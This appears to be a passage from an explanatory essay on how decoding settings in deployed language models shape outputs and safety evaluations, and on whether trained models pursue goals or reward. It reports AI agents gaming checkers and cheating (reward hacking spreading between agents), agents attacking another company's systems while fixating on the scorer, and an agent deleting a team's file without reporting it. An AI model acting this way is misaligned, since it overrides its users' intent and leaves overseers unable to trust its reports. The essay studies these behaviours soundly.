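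*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a k between 2 and 32 because larger values reward flawed reasoning and blur the differences between models. The choice of k affects whether training appears to add abilities, since trained models usually lead at small k. Sampling settings also affect the result, because top-p can exclude a rare solution however large k is.

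Better tests would check the reasoning as well as the answer, with a proof checker where possible. They would list which problems each model solves over repeated runs, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. A useful control would be a second copy of the model trained with its own log-probability as the reward, compared with the copy rewarded for correct answers. Any gain that both copies share doesn't require information from a checker. If only the copy rewarded for correct answers solves further problems, the next step is to estimate how often the base model solves them. A rate of 1 in 200 would support the broad version of the sharpening claim, while a rate too low to detect in many thousands of attempts would suggest that training had added a new ability.

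## Sampling settings in deployed systems

Researchers who run open models can sample at any temperature. The developers of the newest closed models have often fixed the temperature or withdrawn the setting, so users can't change it.

### Who sets the temperature

Google still let users choose a temperature when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, but its *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0. The guide describes the models' reasoning as "optimized for the default setting" and warns that lower temperatures can cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex maths and reasoning.

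On July 21, 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k, meaning developers should stop using them. Two models released that day, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore custom values, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives the same rule for a model released in September.

In a blog post on this change, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out that a request containing an ignored setting still succeeds. A researcher could therefore ask for a temperature of 0, get answers sampled at another temperature, and report the results under the wrong setting. Schmalbach reports that Google plans to make later model generations return an error instead.

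Anthropic made its change with Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to April 16, 2026. The model returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, according to a developer's blog post, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says the settings are ignored. OpenRouter passes requests to other companies' models, so it may remove the settings first. For newer models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three settings and says that some values cause an error.

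OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* explains that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature only when the user turns reasoning off, and that the original GPT-5 models never accept one. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the GPT-6 family also accepts a temperature only with reasoning off. Users can't turn reasoning off in two of those models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't set a temperature for them either.

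| Model | What happens to a custom temperature |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Works, but Google advises 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 Flash | The model ignores it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Non-default values cause an error |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Some values cause an error |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | Causes an error |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Works only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Works only with reasoning off |
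| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported |

Where the fixed temperature is visible, it is usually 1. A user in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* quoted an error message showing that GPT-5 mini allowed only "the default (1) value". In February 2025 Anthropic raised the default in its testing console from 0 to 1, to match the default for programs.

A system that samples at a temperature of 1 can also apply a truncation rule. A sample response from GPT-5.4 pro in Cloudflare's documentation lists a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.98, which removes up to 2% of the probability at each step. In May 2025 Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors. Over 1,000 tokens, the old setting kept out at most about one unlikely token on average, and the new one keeps out up to ten.

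Developers of open-weight models can only advise on sampling settings, since users run the models themselves. DeepSeek's model card for R1, from January 2025, recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, ideally 0.6, to prevent endless repetition or incoherent text. Alibaba's card for Qwen3, from April 2025, recommends a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning, with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20, and tells users not to use greedy decoding.

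### Training temperature and deployment temperature

Google's remark about the default setting suggests a likely technical reason for these rules, but the fuller explanation here is an inference. Reward training scores answers that the model samples at some temperature, so it improves the model's distribution at that temperature. Sampling at another temperature uses a distribution that training never scored.

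The small example shows how the logits depend on this choice. With β = 1, ideal reward training gives B a probability of 0.762 as the first token. If the developers sample at T = 1 during training, B's logit has to exceed A's by 1.161. If they sample at T = 0.6, and the training code applies the same temperature when it calculates probabilities, the gap only has to be 0.697, because dividing by 0.6 makes it 1.161. A user who then samples the second model at T = 1 gets B with a probability of only 0.667. Each model produces its intended distribution only when sampled at the temperature used in its training.

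DeepSeek's published account of R1 fits this explanation. The company sampled at a temperature of 1 in the first large round of reinforcement learning. It lowered the temperature to 0.7 in the last round because higher values produced incoherent text there. The 0.7 setting is close to the 0.6 that DeepSeek recommends to users.

OpenAI's rule fits too, since GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting only when it doesn't produce the long reasoning that reinforcement learning mainly trains. Anthropic's rule fits less neatly, because OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes a model on which users can turn reasoning off but still can't set a temperature.

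Training temperature is probably not the only reason for the fixed setting, because OpenAI also withholds token log-probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and reading them would not make the answers worse. Perhaps the company wants to make its models harder to copy, since log-probabilities give a competitor much more to imitate than text alone. A fixed setting also means that users sample from the model under the same conditions as the developer's own tests, if those tests used the default.

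Changing the temperature can also do little harm, as the earlier accuracy tests between 0 and 1 showed. Google gives no figures with its warning, which mainly concerns long, difficult reasoning, where a model has more chances to get stuck.

### Why reasoning models loop at low temperature

GPT-2's loops repeated phrases, but a reasoning model can also repeat a whole step, such as checking the same equation again and again. Pipis and colleagues studied why this happens by giving a model an artificial task, finding its way through a graph. They knew which moves made progress and which led back to an earlier point.

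They identified two mechanisms. The first is that a useful step can be harder to learn than a safe, repetitive one. Suppose a model has reached a difficult point in a proof. It has learned that people sometimes recheck their work here, so it gives rechecking a probability of 0.3. It has also learned that people usually move on, but not which of ten possible next steps is right, so it gives each a probability of 0.07. Moving on has a total probability of 0.7, but rechecking is the most likely single choice.

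The table treats each of these steps as one token and assumes that the probabilities stay the same after every check.

| Temperature | Chance of rechecking | Average checks before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 34 |
| 0 | 100% | Never moves on |

In practice the odds of escape would probably get worse with each round, as they did in GPT-2's loops.

The second mechanism can occur even when the right step is easy to learn. Suppose two next steps are equally good, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.50 each. This error is harmless at T = 1, but greedy decoding always picks the more probable step. If the errors varied independently from one visit to the next, the model would sometimes take the other step and leave the loop. Pipis and colleagues found that a transformer, the type of network behind most language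 models, tends to repeat its errors, so it makes the same choice each time it returns to a similar point.

A higher temperature helps a model leave a loop but doesn't teach it which step was right. Pipis and colleagues found that responses at high temperature were still much longer than necessary, and they call temperature a stopgap. Better training should therefore reduce looping at every temperature, so results from small open models are only weak evidence about how often a large closed model would loop.

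### Why temperature zero can give different answers

At T = 0 the same prompt often produces different answers, though it should always produce the same one. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* reports Anthropic's statement that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

Rounding is part of the reason. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds up to 101.

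Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that a language model's usual calculations give exactly the same result every time if the inputs, including the batch, are the same. Results are often said to vary because the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of addition, but this explanation is mostly wrong for language models.

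A server processes requests together in groups called *batches*, which vary in size. Its code splits long sums differently depending on the batch size, so the rounding of one user's logits can depend on how many other people are using the service, which the user can't see or control.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when the top two are almost tied. Every later token then follows a different text. If only one token in 1,000 were close enough to a tie for this to happen, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such point, and a chain of reasoning with 20,000 tokens would almost certainly contain several.

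Horace He and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 going on to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

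They rewrote three kinds of calculation (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The rewritten calculations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better version of the attention code.

The same rounding problem affects reward training, where one program usually samples the answers and another calculates the updates. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, so the updates are calculated for a slightly different policy from the one that produced the answers. In one of He and colleagues' training runs, the reward collapsed unless they corrected for this difference. When they made the two programs' probabilities identical, training was stable without a correction.

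### What else stands between the model and the user

Reasoning changes the distribution of answers more directly than rounding does. With r for the reasoning and a for the final answer, as in the formula for voting,

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

An effort setting makes long reasoning more or less likely, which changes the first factor and therefore the probabilities of the final answers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all document these settings, but the defaults differ even between models from the same company. Anthropic sets Claude Fable 5.2 to high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* lists medium as the default for that model, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro defaults to high. Two people who send the same prompt to different models from one company can therefore get different amounts of reasoning without either having chosen a setting.

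Effort levels are also approximate. Google calls its levels relative allowances and notes that even "minimal" doesn't guarantee that reasoning is off. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, asking Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from reasoning. Reasoning counts towards the output limit, so a low limit can end a reply before any visible text appears.

The companies disclose that this reasoning exists but generally withhold its full text. Since Claude 4, in May 2025, Anthropic has by default returned a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted copy of the full text. For Claude Opus 5, users have to request the summary, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Google also returns encrypted records of Gemini 3's reasoning. In Cloudflare's GPT-5.4 pro example, 67 of the 342 output tokens were reasoning, and the summary field was empty.

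It is harder to find out whether a system draws several samples and selects one. OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 pro as using more compute "to think longer and provide more consistent answers". That could mean one longer chain of reasoning, a vote among several chains, or best-of-n. If the system does select among samples, its answers no longer follow the distribution of a single sample, and a reader couldn't tell this from an individual reply.

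Sometimes the model that writes the answer is not the one requested. Claude Fable 5.2 runs safety classifiers that can decline a request, and Anthropic lets developers send declined requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both companies document these substitutions, but someone using an app built on the models may never see the documentation.

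## What an output shows about the model

A model's answer depends on its training, a decoding rule and often some hidden reasoning, so quite different models can produce the same answer. Even so, people often draw large conclusions from a single fact about how models work. Two common ones are that a language model can't pursue anything and that it must pursue reward.

### Does predicting text rule out goals?

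The argument against goals has three premises:

1. A language model outputs the most likely next word.
2. Anything that outputs the most likely next word only imitates text.
3. Anything that only imitates text pursues nothing.

Testing it requires a definition of "pursue". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, uses "agency" roughly to mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting in ways that bring about the preferred states. This definition leaves open whether a model has any experiences.

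Most deployed models sample their tokens, so they do not always produce the most likely one. A base model at T = 1 samples from a forecast of text, but reward training replaces that forecast with a policy.

Even with greedy decoding, the fact that a reward-trained model's output is likely doesn't show that the model is imitating anyone. For example, a chess program could use a network that gives every legal move a probability, and always play the most probable one, without imitating any player. As Marks and colleagues note, networks that started from random parameters have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games. Calling a move "most likely" describes how the program picks it from the network's probabilities, not how those probabilities arose. In the small example, BD became the most likely answer after training because it earned full marks.

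Much of the text a base model imitates comes from people who were trying to do something, such as win an argument, sell a car or find a bug. To predict the next sentence of a negotiation well, a model has to track what each side wants and which offers would help. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story, partly written by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks a former colleague for a reference. He has secretly been pursuing the same job for months, so he gives her a lukewarm one. To continue such a story, a model needs some representation of both people's aims.

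A model that imitates a person well can also achieve what that person wanted. If a model predicts the moves of strong chess players accurately enough, anyone who plays its predictions will win games. Blondel and colleagues showed that the score of the next token can include the value of everything after it, so choosing one token at a time doesn't prevent this.

The training method and the decoding rule aren't enough to determine whether a particular model has goals. Better evidence of goals would be if the model found a new way to reach the same result when someone blocked the usual one.

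### Does training on reward create a desire for reward?

The opposite argument is that training selects for models that earn a high reward, so a capable model will end up wanting reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes this inference.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug or edit the file that records whether the tests passed. A reward optimizer would edit the file if that earned more reward, and would have no reason to fix the bug if nobody were scoring the work. During ordinary training, it may never behave differently from an agent that aims to fix the bug, because fixing the bug also earns the reward.

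In the training methods Turner discusses, reward makes an action more likely in similar situations by strengthening the processing that led to it, or, as Turner puts it, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward mostly strengthens processing about rubbish and bins, because that is mostly what led to the action. It would strengthen thoughts about reward only if they were already contributing. Turner asks why we should expect those thoughts any more than thoughts about the blue walls of the room where the robot was trained.

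Evolution is a counterexample to the argument from selection, because it selected for genetic fitness but people mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then robots that seek reward, the goal or red objects all score the same.

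Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent explores every option. Turner replies that real systems don't. This matters because, as we saw with sampling, training can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces.

Turner's argument is strongest as an objection to inferring that a model wants reward because training selected for reward. It shows that such selection doesn't have to produce that desire, but not that it won't. Turner accepts that reinforcement learning could still happen to train reward optimisers, and thinks capable agents will probably value reward to some degree, though not as their main motive.

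The essay covers only "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions without learning to predict what the actions lead to. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports that gwern considers reward the target of a much broader range of algorithms. The clearest examples are programs that plan by estimating the reward of possible futures and choosing the highest. Best-of-n is a simple case, because the complete system searches for a high score whatever the network inside it does. A simple training method might also produce a network that has learned to plan towards reward internally, so knowing the method isn't enough to tell whether the network pursues reward.

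Language models raise another complication for Turner's argument, which the essay mentions but does not analyse. Before reward training begins, they have already been trained on a lot of text about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning. Even at the start of reward training, a sampled solution can therefore include reasoning about what the tests will check. If that reasoning leads to rewarded answers, training will strengthen it as it would any other reasoning.

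The effect should be greatest where honest work can't succeed. Suppose a task is impossible, 1% of attempts try to fool the checker, and half of those succeed. Only one attempt in 200 then earns a reward, but every rewarded attempt contains reasoning about the checker. An agent trained on many such tasks could learn to pay close attention to how people score it, even if it began with no interest in scores.

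### Simulator, character or policy

Researchers have proposed several ways to describe what a trained model is doing. Each puts the goals, if there are any, in a different place.

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a model trained on prediction to the laws of physics, which determine how a situation develops but don't prefer any outcome. The characters in the generated text, which janus calls simulacra, can have aims, and different prompts bring out different characters. On this view, a threatening message is evidence about the character the prompt evoked, and only indirectly about the model.

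Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed a similar view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* in 2023. They describe a chatbot as playing a part, which lets people use words like "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them literally to the network. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers questions about it, and finally the player gives up and asks what it was. If the player generates that last reply again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object would name the same one each time. The chatbot had a distribution over objects and drew from it only at the end. (A model that first wrote down its choice in hidden reasoning could behave more like the person.)

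Marks and colleagues build on both accounts. They say that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. According to the forum post *LLMs roleplay characters*, developers wanted an assistant that was, for example, cheerful and helpful, and left the base model to work out what kind of person acts like that.

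This account explains an otherwise puzzling result. Researchers trained a model to put security flaws in the code it wrote, and it also began to express a desire to harm people. It did not do so when they trained it on the same code with prompts that asked for the flaws. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of character would write each answer.

Bayes' rule could describe how an output changes the probabilities a model assigns to the characters it might be playing. As an invented example, suppose a model assigns 99% probability to a helpful assistant and 1% to a malicious one. The helpful assistant adds an unrequested flaw to code 0.1% of the time, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one example of such code, the probability of the malicious assistant rises from 1% to 83%. If the user asked for the flaw, and both assistants would comply 90% of the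 time, that probability stays at 1%.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. At one extreme, the network is like a neutral operating system on which the Assistant runs, and any goals belong to the Assistant. At the other, the network is like an actor with alien aims of its own that plays the Assistant only while this is useful. People often draw this second view as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask. An intermediate possibility is that the network contains a *router*, a simple learned mechanism that switches between characters. If training rewarded user engagement, a router could keep switching to whichever character held the user's attention, even if no character aimed to be engaging.

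They give an example in which two of these possibilities produce the same output. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user reads "I don't know" in both cases, though the answer is a lie only when the model is playing Alice.

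A third reading treats the model as a policy shaped by reward. Turner describes a trained agent as carrying out behaviours that past reward has strengthened. To explain an output, one would look at what earned reward in training, and the output need not resemble anything a person or fictional character would do. The self-taught chess network is the extreme case, because it had no human examples to learn a character from. Marks and colleagues accept that much larger amounts of reward training could produce goals that do not belong to any character. They add that their account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

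These readings overlap. In the reward-tilted distribution, π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), the first factor contains everything the model learned from text, including its characters, and the second changes the relative weights of those characters. When answers differ little in reward, describing the model in terms of characters may work well. Large differences, a low β or a long training run without a penalty make behaviour that only the reward explains more likely. The formula describes which answers are likely but doesn't explain how the network produces them.

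### Evidence from ciphers, coin flips and test scores

Even after reward training, a model's accuracy can depend on how probable the right answer is as a piece of text, which suggests that reward training does not completely replace prediction. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this dependence with tasks that have one correct answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was improbable, although the decoding rule was the same in both cases.

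In 2024, the same group tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained with reinforcement learning to reason. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. Reward training had weakened the influence of text probability but not removed it, since o1 was still more accurate when the answer was probable text and used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

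This doesn't show that o1 was only imitating. A person decoding a cipher also finds ordinary sentences easier, because the words already decoded help them guess the rest. Both models are old, and newer ones may depend less on probability.

Marks and colleagues report an experiment in which later training changed predictions that had nothing to do with being helpful. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide the assistant's next task. Heads meant a dice problem, one of the kinds of task the model most prefers, and tails meant a seriously harmful request. The text ended just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, including some in which tails brought the preferred task, it consistently favoured the side that led to that task. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

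For a fair coin, 88% against 1% is a badly wrong forecast, so the trained model is no longer a pure predictor of text. The forecast is also for the user's message, which the Assistant does not write. The network itself may have acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits may affect text outside its own turns, and the experiment doesn't show which. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a data file and completed the file instead of writing a poem. This fits the view that much of the predictor remains.

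Some evidence suggests that models can be interested in scores. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems during a security test in July 2026. An AI system labelled the motives of 100 agents from their records. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the automated scorer, and about 60 as mainly motivated by this, but the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

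An agent that cares more about the scorer than about its assigned task is closer to Turner's reward optimiser than one that merely scores well. But many agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, which an agent interested only in its own score would not do. A loyal character might do that, but loyalty wouldn't explain the agents' interest in scoring. Their written reasoning is limited evidence about what caused their actions, because it is also sampled output.

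### What a single answer hides

The coin experiment depended on having the model's probabilities. With greedy decoding, a model that gives heads a 51% probability prints "heads" every time, and so does one that gives it 99%, so a reader can't tell from the output whether the model was almost evenly divided or nearly certain.

For two options that differ in a single token, the table shows how often the less likely one appears at different temperatures, and the chance of seeing it at least once in ten samples at T = 1.

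| Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | With greedy decoding | Seen in ten samples at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 48% | Never | 99.9% |
| 10% | 1.2% | Never | 65% |
| 1% | 0.01% | Never | 10% |

Ten samples at T = 1 are enough to tell a nearly even split between two answers from a near certainty. Finding out which answer is more likely in a nearly even split takes many more. With 100 samples, the observed share of an option near 50% is typically off by about 5 percentage points, so 51/49 and 49/51 look alike. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is half a point. Repeating the prompt at T = 0 adds little, because the model gives the same answer each time, apart from the effects of rounding.

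Greedy decoding can also misrepresent what a model usually does. Suppose that, when sampled, a model refuses a request 40% of the time, always starting with the same token, and complies the other 60% of the time, starting with one of ten other tokens, each with a probability of 6%. With greedy decoding, the model refuses every time, so someone testing it this way would conclude that it is safe, even though it complies in most samples.

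Even a well-measured probability shows only how often the model gives an answer. If the model is well calibrated, that frequency is also close to the chance that the answer is right.

### Behaviour as a rate

A sampled model may cheat on some runs and not on others, so "Does this model cheat?" is often a poor question. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, reports cheating as a percentage of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

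*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table shows three of the published rates, and what they imply if every run has the same independent chance of cheating.

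| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of no cheating in 25 runs | Expected cases in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 82% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 12% | 80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Almost zero | 628 |

Someone who ran GPT-6.2 Astra 25 times would probably see no cheating and might conclude that it never cheats. A company that ran the same model 1,000 times should expect about eight cases.

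A clean test therefore only limits how high the rate can plausibly be. Even if the true rate were 11%, 25 runs would all be clean about 5% of the time. For larger tests, n clean runs rule out a rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate of 0.8% takes about 375 clean runs.

An average also doesn't show where the behaviour happens. A model that averages 0.8% over 25 scenarios could cheat 0.8% of the time in each one, or 20% of the time in one and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would face a rate 25 times the published figure. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so a very low average may depend on only a few runs.

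A model's output also depends on its instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with the one that warned most strongly against cheating. Each rate describes the models with a particular prompt, so neither is their "real" rate.

What an agent has seen can matter even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents shared a record of their team's work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. When it showed that a teammate had cheated and the work had been accepted, 94% did. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier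 record had been empty.

If the rates of 33% and 94% applied to a real team, the overall rate would be 39% when a tenth of the agents had seen an accepted cheat and 64% when half had, with the same parameters in both cases. Vaid's results also undermine the assumption that runs are independent. When agents can read one another's work, a single cheat can lead to many more, so a rate measured on isolated agents may be far too low for a group.

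### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some behaviours are too rare for any practical test to catch directly. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes a model give dangerous instructions half the time, and no other prompt does. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these prompts. A million prompts from users would include about 100 of them and produce about 50 dangerous answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt in a small test will produce the behaviour, which gives more information than recording only whether it did. A prompt with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly look safe when someone tries it. But the highest probabilities in the test show how quickly the maximum rises as the number of prompts grows.

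In a simplified version of the calculation, the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts, so it grows tenfold when the number of prompts does. If this continued, the highest probability among a million prompts would be one in 100. Jones and colleagues extrapolate on a different scale, which keeps every forecast below 1. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

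The method assumes that users' prompts resemble the tested ones. A new kind of use, or a group of agents that influence one another, can break that assumption. The method also works best for people who can read the model's probabilities, which the newest closed models often don't provide. Without those probabilities, someone would need millions of samples from a single prompt to measure a probability of one in a million.

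A forecast also applies only to the way the model was sampled. Suppose one token determines whether an agent cheats, and the token for cheating has a probability of 0.8% at T = 1. The table shows how the cheating rate varies when only the decoding settings change. The last row assumes that the scorer always prefers the cheat.

| Decoding settings | Cheating rate | Expected cases in a million runs |
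|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.0065% | 65 |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-16 at T = 1 | 12% | 121,000 |

Real cheating usually depends on many tokens, so the changes would be less regular. A lower temperature could make cheating more common, as it did for BD in the small example. A test result applies only to the decoding settings used. A developer who tests a model with greedy decoding and then releases it at a temperature of 1 has not measured how often users will see the behaviour.
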